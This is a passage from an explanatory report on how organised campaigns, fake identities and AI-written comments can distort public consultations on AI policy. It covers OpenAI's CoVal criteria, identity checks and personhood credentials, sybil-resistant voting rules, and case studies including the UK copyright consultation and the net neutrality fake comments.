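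This review makes capture harder, because a campaign that filled the sample would still have to convince the company's staff. But the staff can also overrule a genuine majority. An outsider who sees that OpenAI rejected a popular proposal can't tell from the rejection alone whether the company resisted a campaign or ignored the public. This ambiguity is likely to come up again, because OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a feedback mechanism in which the company is investing.

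### Criteria that other participants never see

The same study collected written criteria for good answers, later released as a dataset in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has only its author's rating.

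Unlike a Polis conversation, this design gives a campaign's members nothing to vote for. A participant can't tell others to support criterion number seven, and early support can't make a criterion more visible. Targeting a particular prompt would also be difficult if OpenAI assigned prompts at random. An average of about 17 participants rated each prompt, so a campaign would then need about 180 of the 1,000 participants to expect three of them on that prompt.

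The full version of CoVal keeps all the usable criteria, so copies of the same criterion can still add up. For each criterion it satisfies, a model's answer earns points equal to the average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated the criterion. A criterion with an average of 6 from 16 people is worth 6 × 2 = 12 points, and a written-in criterion that its author rates at 10 is worth 10. If five people could rate one shared criterion at 10, it would be worth about 15 points, but if they each write it in separately and rate it at 10, the five copies are worth 50. Hiding criteria prevents people from piling votes onto one entry, but members who agreed on the wording beforehand could gain more by writing in copies than by voting for a shared criterion.

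The shorter version, CoVal-core, deals with this by merging criteria that mean the same thing and adjusting their scores. It then keeps up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. A criterion rated 10 by a single author would rank above one that 17 people rated 8 on average, unless the adjustment accounts for the number of raters. Human reviewers also check the result.

Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. In both groups, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. Testing criteria on people who had no part in writing them is a good general test for capture, because criteria written by a campaign should predict newcomers' choices much less well than those of the original group.

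### Who writes the questions

A representative group still answers questions that somebody else wrote. The wearables forum offered five proposals for public places. Four would let users, companies, governments or the AI assistant decide how people could use the glasses, and the fifth would set no rules. None was a ban, so a participant who wanted one could only choose the government option and hope that governments would impose it. Meta, which organised the forum, sells AI glasses. In the closing survey, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

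OpenAI chose its prompts in advance too, and lists this among the study's limitations. Participants also judged each answer without considering trade-offs between principles. For example, they could prefer a more permissive reply to a request for erotica without having to think about children who might use the same product.

A campaign that can't get its members into the sample can therefore try to influence the people who prepare the briefing material. An advisory committee vetted the briefing for the wearables forum and supplied many of its experts. For the forum on agents, groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project vetted the briefing, and some of those involved also sat on the expert panels. Outside vetting helps protect against a company writing a briefing to suit itself, but it also means that one paragraph accepted by a committee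 would reach all 503 participants, far more people than most campaigns could recruit.

Openly asking a committee to include an argument is ordinary advocacy, and the committee may be right to agree. Conveners can make these decisions easier to judge by publishing who asked for what and which proposals they left out. Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI developers and national governments. That would take the agenda away from the companies, but lobbyists would then turn to whoever drafted it.

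### Choosing which arguments people read

A few hundred people can share one briefing, but if 100,000 people submit arguments, software has to pick a short list for each voter, and an organised group can try to fill that list with its own arguments. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) propose a published rule for picking the arguments and test it in simulations against coalitions of authenticated voters, each a real person with one vote.

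In their system, people vote for or against a proposal and can cite an argument that somebody has already submitted, which counts as an endorsement, or write a new one. Authors can link their argument to another that it reinforces or rebuts. The software scores each argument as follows:

score = own endorsements + α × (weighted endorsements of the arguments it reinforces) + β × (weighted endorsements of the arguments it rebuts)

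Voters see the highest-scoring arguments on each side and can set α and β themselves. In one example, a city is considering more night buses. The argument that they would reduce drink-driving crashes has 31 endorsements and rebuts a complaint about noise that has 9. With β at 0.5 and full weight on the link, it scores 35.5. The argument that the extra buses would cost little has 12 endorsements, but it rebuts a complaint about the subsidy that has 39, so it scores 31.5.

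Links pointing to an argument add nothing to its score, so a campaign can't promote a favourite by linking everything to it. But a campaign could write hundreds of arguments that each link to a popular one. The proposed defence weights each link by the number of different people who asserted it, divided by the number who have voted on the side of the argument it points to. If 500 people have voted on that side, one person's link to an argument with 40 endorsements adds 0.04 points to the linking argument instead of 20.

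Syed and colleagues simulated 1,000 voters, each with a list of 20 arguments, and 30 possible reasons on each side. They measured coverage, the average share of each side's reasons that appeared in a voter's list. In the most damaging attack, every coalition member wrote new arguments that repeated the same two reasons and linked them to the two most endorsed arguments.

| How the software picks the list | No coalition | Coalition of 10% | Coalition of 25% |
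|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, with all links at full weight | 82% | 44% | 22% |
| The rule, with links weighted by number of people | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| Endorsements only, ignoring links | 82% | 65% | 44% |
| Random choice | 82% | 65% | 44% |

(The paper's abstract gives 34% and 44% for the two versions of the rule against the largest coalition, but its detailed results give the lower figures in the table.)

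Weighting the links helps, but a random list still covers more reasons. Syed and colleagues point out that order matters too, because few people read 20 arguments. Against the largest coalition, the first five arguments covered 32% of the reasons under their rule and 19% in a random list. Ranking by endorsements alone covered 34%, so the credit for links did more harm than good in this attack. The credit was useful in runs with no coalition where many submissions gave no real reason. When 70% of new arguments gave none, the rule covered up to 58% of the reasons, compared with 51% for the simpler methods. On these figures, a convener who expects a campaign more than many empty comments would do better to rank by endorsements alone.

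Most of the loss in coverage came from repeating the same reasons. A coalition of 25% that was just as active but gave varied reasons reduced coverage by only 7 points, while giving the same reasons reduced it by another 38. The simulation tracks reasons, not wording, so rewording every copy with AI would not reduce the harm.

The coalition did worse when its members worked together more closely. In another test, groups of members shared one argument per side and all asserted the same links, which defeats the weighting. With groups of 50, coverage was 76%, close to the level without a coalition. Instead of writing roughly 250 arguments, the members shared only 10, too few to crowd out many others.

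Syed and colleagues call such coordination counterproductive, but whether it is depends on what the campaign wants. Coverage falls when voters miss other people's reasons. Most campaigns would be content for voters to read those reasons as long as they read the campaign's own argument first. An argument that a large group endorses will probably be near the top of everyone's list. The simulation can't show whether that would win votes, because the simulated voters never change their minds.

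Average coverage also obscures how unevenly voters are affected. With a coalition of 15% and weighted links, average coverage was 52%, but 58% of voters saw fewer than half the reasons on at least one side. Syed and colleagues recommend that a convener who sets a minimum standard for certifying a poll base it on this imbalance.

Without a coalition, lengthening the list from 5 arguments per side to 30 raised coverage from 45% to 83%, although real voters may not read 60 arguments. The results also depend on the simulated voters' habits, in particular that they rarely endorse empty arguments. Syed and colleagues did not examine whether ranking by endorsements pushes minority positions down the list, which would put an unorganised minority at a disadvantage even without a campaign.

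## Verifying that each participant is one real person

In the simulations of argument lists, every voter had one vote. The convener of an open call has to enforce that limit, because otherwise one person can sign up fifty times. Security researchers call this a sybil attack. A sybil is one of several identities controlled by one actor in a system that assumes one identity per person.

An attacker needs fewer fake accounts when turnout is low. Mohaisen and Kim (2013) note in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* that normally no more than about 1% of users vote on any item in an online recommendation system, so an attacker can outvote them all with slightly more fake accounts than there are voters. In the earlier example of a million adults, 1,961 fake accounts would have outnumbered the 1,960 people whom nobody organised.

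Mohaisen and Kim trace the standard analysis to a 2002 paper by John Douceur, who concluded that only a trusted authority that checks every identity can eliminate sybils. The alternative is to test for resources that one attacker would struggle to gather, such as computing power or internet addresses in many places. Such tests make fake identities harder to create but don't rule them out.

### Common checks and their weaknesses

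| Check | What passing it shows | Cost to the participant | Who it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official document | Someone presented a document that looks valid | Anonymity | People without documents |
| Phone number or payment | Someone controls a number or a card | A little time, sometimes money | People with no phone or card of their own |
| Iris or face scan | This person has not enrolled before | A trip to a scanner and biometric data | People who live far from a scanner or refuse the scan |
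| Vouching | Existing members trust this person | Finding people to vouch | Newcomers and people with few contacts |
| Personhood credential | An issuer accepted this person once | Enrolment | Anyone the issuer can't or won't enrol |

A document check limits each person to one vote only if the convener also records which documents people have already used. Identity evidence is also becoming easier to fake. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, report that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Asking only for a name and address is even weaker, as the net neutrality comments showed. Some national schemes, such as Estonia's identity card, provide strong proof online, but they reveal which citizen is acting. About 850 million people have no official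 identity document.

Phone and payment checks are already common, and X requires a unique phone number from Community Notes contributors. Adler and colleagues point out that virtual phone numbers and virtual cards are easy to get in bulk. They cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. A fee also deters people on low incomes more than it deters a well-funded campaign.

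Some biometric schemes are designed for proof of personhood, which means showing that an account belongs to one unique human. The largest in 2024, according to Adler and colleagues, was World, co-founded by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. A sphere called an Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, and the person then receives World ID (Torpey, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, 2026). Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives the company's count of about 17.9 million sign-ups worldwide, with roughly 1.1 million in North America, so a US consultation that accepted only World ID would turn away more than 99% of adults. World's app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World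 Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

Vouching uses the pattern of trust between members. Real people tend to know each other through many overlapping links, so a random walk from person to person can end up almost anywhere in a network of a million after 10 to 15 steps. An attacker can link fake accounts to each other freely but has to persuade real people to link to them, so few walks cross from the real members to the fakes. Mohaisen and Kim stress that this depends on links reflecting real trust and on the network having no large group that is only thinly connected to the rest. A close-knit minority could break the second condition and look like a cluster of fakes. Vouching is deployed only on a small scale. Proof of Humanity, which uses it, had about 17,000 members in 2022.

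Any of these checks can make turnout more unequal, because committed supporters will put up with more trouble than other people. Suppose a check deters 10% of the 2,000 campaign supporters in the earlier example and half of the 1,960 others. The view's share of the input rises from 50.5% to about 65%, although every participant is real. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, expect organisations that want many users to avoid burdensome checks simply because they discourage people from taking part.

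### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose a credential that proves its holder is a person without revealing anything else about them. The issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential and take steps to stop other people from using it. The credential must also prevent anyone from linking the holder's activity on different services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

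In a vote on AI principles, the credential would work as follows:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, which checks that it has not already given them a credential. A government could offer one to each holder of a tax number, for example.
2. On the voting site, the person's device supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they hold a valid credential without showing which one.
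3. The site knows the person by a pseudonym that works only there. It can refuse a second vote from the same credential, but it can't match the pseudonym to the person's activity elsewhere.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. Each person can then get one credential from each issuer. That limit is good enough for keeping bots off a social network, but it is a problem for a vote. If a convener accepts three issuers, anyone can vote three times, and a campaign would tell its supporters to do so. In the example, 2,000 supporters with three votes each would make up 75% of the input if everyone else voted once. For any one vote, a convener should therefore accept only one issuer, even though this will put off people who distrust it, or find another way to stop people from using several.

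British Columbia was already issuing a similar credential in 2024. World has far more users, but Adler and colleagues did not assess whether it meets their two requirements. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and they thank an employee of World's parent company for contributing ideas, though they say they endorse no particular scheme.

### Why false names leave so few voting rules

Some sybils will get past any check, so theorists have asked whether a voting rule could make extra identities useless. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer also requires that no voter ever benefits from not voting, and identifies the rules that meet both conditions and treat all options alike.

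Suppose people are voting between two options, A and B, and each already has at least one vote. If another vote for A raised A's chance of winning, a supporter of A would gain by inventing a voter. If it lowered A's chance, a real supporter of A would do better not to vote. To avoid both incentives, the voting rule must give additional votes no effect. Since the rule also treats both options alike, each must win with probability one half, even when the vote is 999 to 1.

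With more than two options, the rule draws two at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. Otherwise, a coin flip decides between them. The rule may also ignore the votes with some fixed probability and pick any option at random. No convener would want this rule, because one opponent can turn an almost unanimous decision into a coin flip.

The result assumes that extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer give each extra vote a cost. They find that the best rule for two options then picks the majority's choice with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows, which is a good argument for even an imperfect identity check. But if the rule must also withstand coalitions whose members share the costs, that probability is relatively low in a large electorate. Organised campaigns can easily share costs,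 so the first finding applies mainly to people acting alone.

### Giving the status quo an advantage

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, avoid the coin toss by no longer treating the options alike. Their rules favour the status quo and aim for two properties:

- **Safety:** sybils can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters.
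- **Liveness:** genuine voters can change the status quo even if every sybil opposes them.

Let σ be the fraction of voters who are sybils, and suppose everyone votes on a single proposal. In the worst case for safety, every sybil supports it. The sybils and half of the genuine voters together make up σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2 of the vote. If the proposal needs more than this, it can pass only if a majority of genuine voters support it.

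The worst case for liveness is that every sybil votes against a change. Genuine voters' share of the total, 1 − σ, exceeds 1/2 + σ/2 only if σ is less than one third. Above that limit, sybils can block every change, though they still can't force one.

Suppose 100 accounts vote on adding a principle to a constitution.

| Sybils | Votes needed to pass | Genuine votes needed if all sybils support it | Genuine votes needed if all sybils oppose it |
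|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 51 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| 10 | 56 | 46 of 90 | 56 of 90 |
| 20 | 61 | 41 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
| 33 | 67 | 34 of 67 | 67 of 67 |
| 34 | 68 | 34 of 66 | Impossible |

With 20 sybils, the rule is safe, because a principle they all support still needs votes from 41 of the 80 genuine voters, which is a majority. But if the sybils oppose the principle, it needs votes from 76% of the genuine voters.

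This caution suits some decisions better than others. In *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue that every ballot should include the status quo, since leaving it out amounts to vetoing it. They repeat an example in which one proposal gets the most first-choice votes, four of nine, although the other five voters would rather change nothing. For a new AI constitution, the status quo option would be to adopt none. When a developer is revising existing rules, however, a higher threshold protects whatever the developer wrote before. The method can also only help decide whether to make a change, not correct an estimate of how many people hold a view.

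Abstention is a more serious difficulty. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to genuine voters who abstain. To be safe, a convener in effect has to count each of them as a vote for the status quo. If σ is now the fraction of the whole electorate that is sybils and μ is the fraction that abstains, safety and liveness are both possible only when 3σ + 2μ is less than 1. With 10 sybils and 20 abstainers in an electorate of 100, a proposal would need 56 of the 80 votes cast.

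Once half the electorate abstains, no rule can guarantee both properties, even with no sybils. In most open processes, far more than half abstain. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. In the example of a million adults, only 0.4% did.

The condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1 if the people who vote are a random sample of the genuine voters. This is the original one-third limit applied to the votes cast. Random selection therefore helps against both fake identities and uneven turnout, provided the people selected take part.

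### What verification can and can't do about real supporters

The theory so far concerns sybils, identities that don't belong to separate people, and the campaign in the earlier example has none. Each of its 2,000 supporters can show a passport, answer a phone, sit for an iris scan and find friends to vouch for them. Without sybils, the threshold falls back to a simple majority, and their proposal passes with 50.5%. No uniqueness check can prevent this, because such a check should admit all of these supporters.

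Verification limits each supporter to one vote. Without it, 100 determined people could open 20 accounts each and look like 2,000 people. With one account each, they would make up about 5% of the input in the example.

To reach 2,000 participants, the organiser then has to recruit 1,900 more people who agree and are willing to act, which may be hard. At the 0.16% response rate of Act.IL's registered users, this would take a mailing list of 1.25 million people for all 2,000 participants, more than the adult population in the example. A campaign with more committed members would need a much shorter list, but it would still have to find real people.

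Verification also makes audits possible. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters to estimate the share of sybils, and adding a margin for error before setting the threshold. If a convener thoroughly checks 300 randomly chosen participants and all are genuine, the share of sybils is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Participants who don't respond to the audit should count as possible sybils, since the operator of a fake account has good reason to ignore it. Conitzer (2007), in *Limited Verification of Identities*, shows that a convener can remove the incentive to use several identities by checking whether well-chosen subsets of votes came from different people and discarding votes that fail.

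Unlinkable credentials make audits harder, because the convener doesn't know whom to phone. Before the result becomes final, the convener could instead ask the people using a random sample of accounts to prove again that they hold their credentials. That would catch some borrowed credentials, but it wouldn't reveal who asked the credential holders to take part.

### Rented credentials and AI delegates

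A credential shows that a real person enrolled, but someone else may be using it. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", in which people pass a personhood check and then hand their accounts to bots. If an organiser rents 500 credentials and decides how each one votes, the credentials are sybils in the sense used here, even though 500 real people own them. Supporters who are paid to take part but vote as they really think are not sybils. The payment may still be a reason to discount their votes, since it raises the turnout of one side.

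Anyone who rents out a credential gives up their own vote, but people who were never going to vote lose nothing by this, and in an open consultation that is nearly everyone. If people charged $20 each, an organiser could rent as many credentials as a typical Polis conversation has participants (332) for $6,640.

Issuers can make renting credentials harder by letting them expire or by checking regularly that the original holder still has them. A stricter check might resemble World's product for Zoom video calls, which, according to Torpey, compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and frames from the call, then marks the participant as human for 24 hours by default. Employers can extend this to 30 days, which would give an account's owner plenty of time to hand the account over. A face match at the moment of voting would prevent someone else from voting with the account, but it couldn't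 stop the owner from voting as a buyer asked.

AI agents, software that acts for its user, raise a similar question even when nothing is sold. Adler and colleagues suggest linking agents to their users' credentials, so that one person with fifty agents can't pass for fifty people. Axios reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to verify that a human approved certain actions by AI systems.

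The useful distinction is who decides the vote. If a woman tells her own agent what she thinks and has it fill in the form, she is one sincere participant. If she reads and approves answers that a campaign's software drafted, her vote is still hers, but it isn't independent. If she installs the software and never looks at it again, the campaign controls her vote and those of everyone else who did the same, so their accounts are effectively sybils.

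A convener could require people to approve their final answers, but tapping a button to approve them is weak evidence that anyone read them. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that services may struggle to detect a person who signs up properly and then lets an AI take over. A convener who needs to rule this out will probably have to use live discussion.

### Privacy and exclusion

People may keep quiet about a government or an AI company if they think someone could trace their comments. Supporters of personhood credentials reply that unlinkable pseudonyms protect people better than the identity checks that organisations might otherwise demand. That is a strong argument for choosing credentials over passport checks, but a weaker one for choosing them over no checks at all. Adler and colleagues concede that people must also believe they are anonymous, and that credentials don't prevent ordinary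 browser tracking.

Authorities in several places have acted against biometric enrolment. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in 2024 after finding its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of data collected there, and the Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order. World replies that people don't have to give the company their photographs, and it points to its open-source code. A signed copy of the Orb's image stays on the user's phone. This addresses concerns about storage, but the Kenyan court and the Philippine commission based their decisions on consent, which they found invalid because World had offered people cryptocurrency.

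Issuers also gain power, because they could create false credentials for their own use. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits to guard against this. The choice of issuer matters especially when an AI developer consults the public about its own models. If OpenAI used World ID for such a consultation, an organisation co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive would certify the participants. Even if nobody interfered, an issuer with no connection to the company would be easier to trust.

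Requiring credentials could exclude people, because refugees and others without papers may be unable to enrol and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues reply that several competing issuers would give people alternatives, and that services can make credentials optional. They also hope that credentials will reach some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity, but a convener has to work with the credentials people already hold.

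A convener can reduce the problem by verifying people only where the count matters. An objection to a draft rule is just as useful from someone without identity documents, so an open process can read every comment and count only verified votes. If the convener draws participants by lot from an address list, it can mail each one a single-use code, which limits each invitation to one response without any scan. Another member of the household could still use the code.

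## Handling mass campaigns in public comment

Most government consultations accept comments from anyone without verifying who they are, so officials usually find out about a campaign when its comments arrive. They then have to read the comments, work out what the numbers mean, and explain the result to people who may have thought their comments would be counted as votes.

### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

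From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the UK government asked how copyright law should apply when developers train AI models on other people's work. It offered four options and said it preferred option 3. The results below cover only responses to its online survey and come from its progress statement to Parliament, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Option | Effect on AI training | Share of online respondents |
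|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copyright law stays as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Developers need a licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2 | Developers may mine copyrighted works for data without permission | 0.5% |
| 3 | Developers may do so unless the rights holder opts out, with supporting measures on transparency | 3% |

The other 1.5% gave no preference. The government received 11,520 responses in all, 10,110 through the survey and 1,410 by email. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a "well-coordinated campaign" by rights holders against any change that might let developers use their work without permission. Over 3,000 responses, which the government described as just under a third, used template letters or survey answers that organisations had distributed.

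Deleting the template responses would hardly change the result. Suppose there were 3,840 of them, exactly a third of all responses, and that all came through the online survey and backed option 1. Without them, option 1's share of the online responses would fall from 88% to about 81%, and option 3 would have about 5%. The 81% is no more representative of the public than the 88%, because many people who wrote their own answers may have heard about the consultation from the same organisations.

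After the consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every response without using AI or other automated tools. A taskforce of about 80 officials and analysts read roughly 144 responses each. They recorded the themes and whether the respondent was broadly positive or negative on each question, along with more complex proposals. Their coding showed which views went together. For example, people who wanted licensing often also wanted developers to disclose their training data. At 144 responses each, a million comments would require about 7,000 readers.

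In March 2026, the *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* said the UK government no longer preferred option 3, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries. Some people in AI and research had also criticised option 3 because they thought it would be more restrictive than the rules elsewhere.

The government did not adopt option 1 either, so the campaign did not get the law it asked for, though it may have helped to block a proposal. The government concluded that there was "no consensus" on how to meet its aims, which suggests that it was not counting the responses as votes.

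### What the wider public thought

A representative survey can show whether few people share the campaign's view or many do and its supporters were just better organised. For *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), YouGov asked 2,911 UK adults in December 2025 to choose between two statements. The first was that the use of copyrighted or publicly available data for AI training should be restricted unless creators give explicit permission and are compensated. The second was that lawful access to such material is necessary to keep the UK competitive. The first was chosen by 70% of respondents, and the second by fewer than one in five.

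So the campaign amplified a view that most people already seemed to share. The odds formula from the turnout example gives a rough estimate of how much. Among online respondents, 88% chose licensing and 3.5% chose one of the two exceptions, odds of about 25 to 1. In the survey, the odds were at least 3.5 to 1. If both had asked the same question, supporters of licensing would have been up to seven times as likely to respond as supporters of an exception. In the earlier example, supporters of a view held by 2% of people had to be 49 times as likely to respond for that view to reach a majority.

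The questions were not the same, however. Stone treats the second statement as a measure of support for option 3, but that statement did not mention an opt-out. Someone who would accept AI training with a working opt-out might still have preferred the first statement.

Polls by interested parties show how much wording can matter. A YouGov survey of 2,221 adults for a publisher, reported in InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*, found that 67% wanted companies to pay for the content they had used and 9% did not. CCIA, a technology industry association, asked a different question. Its *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) reports that supporters of letting AI models learn from "publicly available online content" outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points. Its description of the question mentions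 websites, blogs and news articles, but not permission or payment. The two results can be compatible, since people can accept a model learning from a newspaper's website and still want the newspaper to be paid.

The campaign probably did not create the majority for permission and payment. Two months before the consultation opened, YouGov asked when AI companies should be able to "scrape" (automatically extract) content from publishers and artists for training (*Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content*, 2024). When YouGov asked again in March 2026, no answer's share had changed by more than four points.

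On this evidence, the consultation was not captured. The government acknowledged that most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries, and it did not present the 88% as the view of the country. Some press coverage was less careful. The headline of TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* described the 3% of respondents who backed option 3 as 3% of "the public".

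A convener who needs arguments as well as an estimate of public opinion should commission the survey before the consultation opens and offer the same response options in each. Otherwise each side can commission its own poll once it knows which wording favors it.

### US law on comments

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency making a rule publishes a proposal, invites "data, views, or arguments", considers the relevant ones and explains the final rule. Courts also require it to answer any comment that raises a significant issue. But Marcum and Paine, who have both worked on public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Act does not require an agency to consider the volume of comments.

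Suppose an agency proposes a safety test for AI systems. If one engineer explains that the test would miss the failure it is meant to catch, the agency has to address that point, but it has almost nothing to answer if a million people write "withdraw this rule" without giving a reason.

It is less clear whether an agency should also treat comments as evidence of public opinion. The law gives few clear answers, according to the Federalist Society panel discussion *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*. The panel's description says that the public tends to see commenting as a vote, while regulators value only technical information. A campaign's supporters can therefore put real effort into comments that the agency gives little weight.

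The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, published nonbinding advice on mass comments in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021). The advice distinguishes three kinds of comment.

| Kind of comment | Definition | Main advice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Large volumes from the public, including organised copies | Group copies with software, include every copy in the reported total and, if resources permit, report the number of copies separately |
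| Computer-generated | Software produced the substance | Flag these comments or store them separately, and disclose any that the agency relies on |
| Falsely attributed | The named person did not submit it | Let that person ask for removal or anonymity, even after the deadline |

An agency may display one comment from a set of identical ones if it explains how people can check that it received theirs. It may also invite organisers to send one comment with many signatures instead of many copies. The recommendation deliberately takes no position on whether the number of comments should influence a decision.

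AI has since blurred these categories. If a woman asks a chatbot to turn her complaint into a letter and submits it, her comment is genuine, but software produced much of its substance. A campaign that does the same for 5,000 willing supporters submits mass comments that may also be computer-generated. If an agency flags both the same way, its readers will learn little about who took part. The Conference returned to the subject in October 2026, when it asked the public how agencies should process comments.

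US agencies do not need a person to read every comment, as the UK does. Texifter, which sells software for analysing comments, quotes earlier advice from the Conference that the law does not require a person to read every copy of an identical comment. Skipping the duplicates can save a lot of work, but someone still has to read whatever supporters have added to the standard text.

### Fabricated and genuine comments on net neutrality

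The public comments on the 2017 net neutrality proposal show why an agency has to separate fake comments from genuine campaigns before counting them. Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. The other 4 million or more were about as many as the Environmental Protection Agency received on its Clean Power Plan. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* describes how the broadband industry funded millions of the comments to create a false impression of opposition to the net neutrality rules.

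A genuine template response is evidence that one person agreed with it enough to send it, but a fake comment submitted in someone else's name is not, because that person may hold the opposite view. If an agency discards all repeated text to remove fakes, it will also discard comments from real people. Free Press made this objection while the Conference was drafting its recommendation, warning that the proposal might "denigrate" mass comments as disruptive. The final version states that widespread participation, including through mass comments, is not a problem in itself.

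The argument in a fabricated comment can still be sound. If an agency relies on a comment it knows was filed under a false name, the Conference recommends putting an anonymised copy in the docket and disclosing this in the final rule. The agency can then use the argument without counting the supposed author as a supporter.

### How comment totals mislead

Even without fake comments, a published total may not be a count of people. Until September 2026, the comment form on Regulations.gov, the website that many US agencies use, asked anyone who attached a file how many people or organisations it represented. The sender could enter any number up to 999,999, and the website added it to the public total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and the total rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*,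 2026).

Reporters cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules as a measure of public interest. The true number was about 164,000, still a very large response but only about a third of the reported figure.

The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and soon afterwards relabelled the total as a count of submissions. As of October 2026, it had not corrected the old totals.

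| Proposal | Received | Posted | Explanation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management test docket | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Mostly the researchers' test |
| Federal grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated total |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably an inflated total |
| EPA rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | Probably one posted letter standing for many copies |
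| A Forest Service proposal | 19,826 | 19,826 | No gap |

The number of posted comments can mislead in the other direction, by leaving out nearly all of a mass campaign's supporters. On the waters rule, the EPA posted 47 representative letters, each standing for a mass campaign. If these account for the whole gap, the average campaign sent about 2,500 copies that don't appear in the docket.

The removed question was also useful because it let the total reflect a petition with thousands of signatures. If such a petition now counts as one submission, organisers who want an impressive number have a reason to send thousands of separate copies, which makes more work for everyone. A better form would keep the question and report claimed signatures separately from submissions.

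### The South Coast air district

In June 2025, the board of California's South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, though its agenda items normally attract fewer than ten comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy software, under a contract with Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility.

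Staff became suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages had come from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and that another thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written. The district contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it.

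Those three denials are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even among the 172, anywhere from 2% (only the three who denied it) to 99% (everyone except the two who confirmed) could have sent no comment. If the five replies were a random sample of all the senders, the share of false emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The people who replied probably weren't a random sample. Those who were surprised to learn of an email in their name may have been more likely to reply, which would exaggerate the problem. But nobody replies from an invented address, which would hide part of it. Some people may also have clicked a button on a campaign page and forgotten about it. The district reasonably called its check inconclusive.

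Contacting more people in the same way would not have helped much, because if the district had chosen the 172 at random and all of them had answered, the margin of error would have been only about 7 percentage points. The district would do better to take a smaller random sample and follow up by phone and letter. With 50 replies from 60 people, only 17% of the sample would remain unknown. The district told its board in March 2026 that it was considering a more aggressive check and a secure website for comments.

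CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirms that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. His denial conflicts with the headline of GovTech's reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but the article itself says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Even if true, the denial doesn't settle the more important question of whether people consented to the messages being sent.

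Clevinger also described outreach to more than half a million people in the company's database. If each email came from a different person, the response rate was about 4%, which is 25 times the share of Act.IL's users who retweeted. Two rounds of messages about household costs might produce that rate, so it isn't suspicious in itself. Even if every email was genuine, the senders made up only about one in 850 of the district's residents.

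### Whether campaigns change rules

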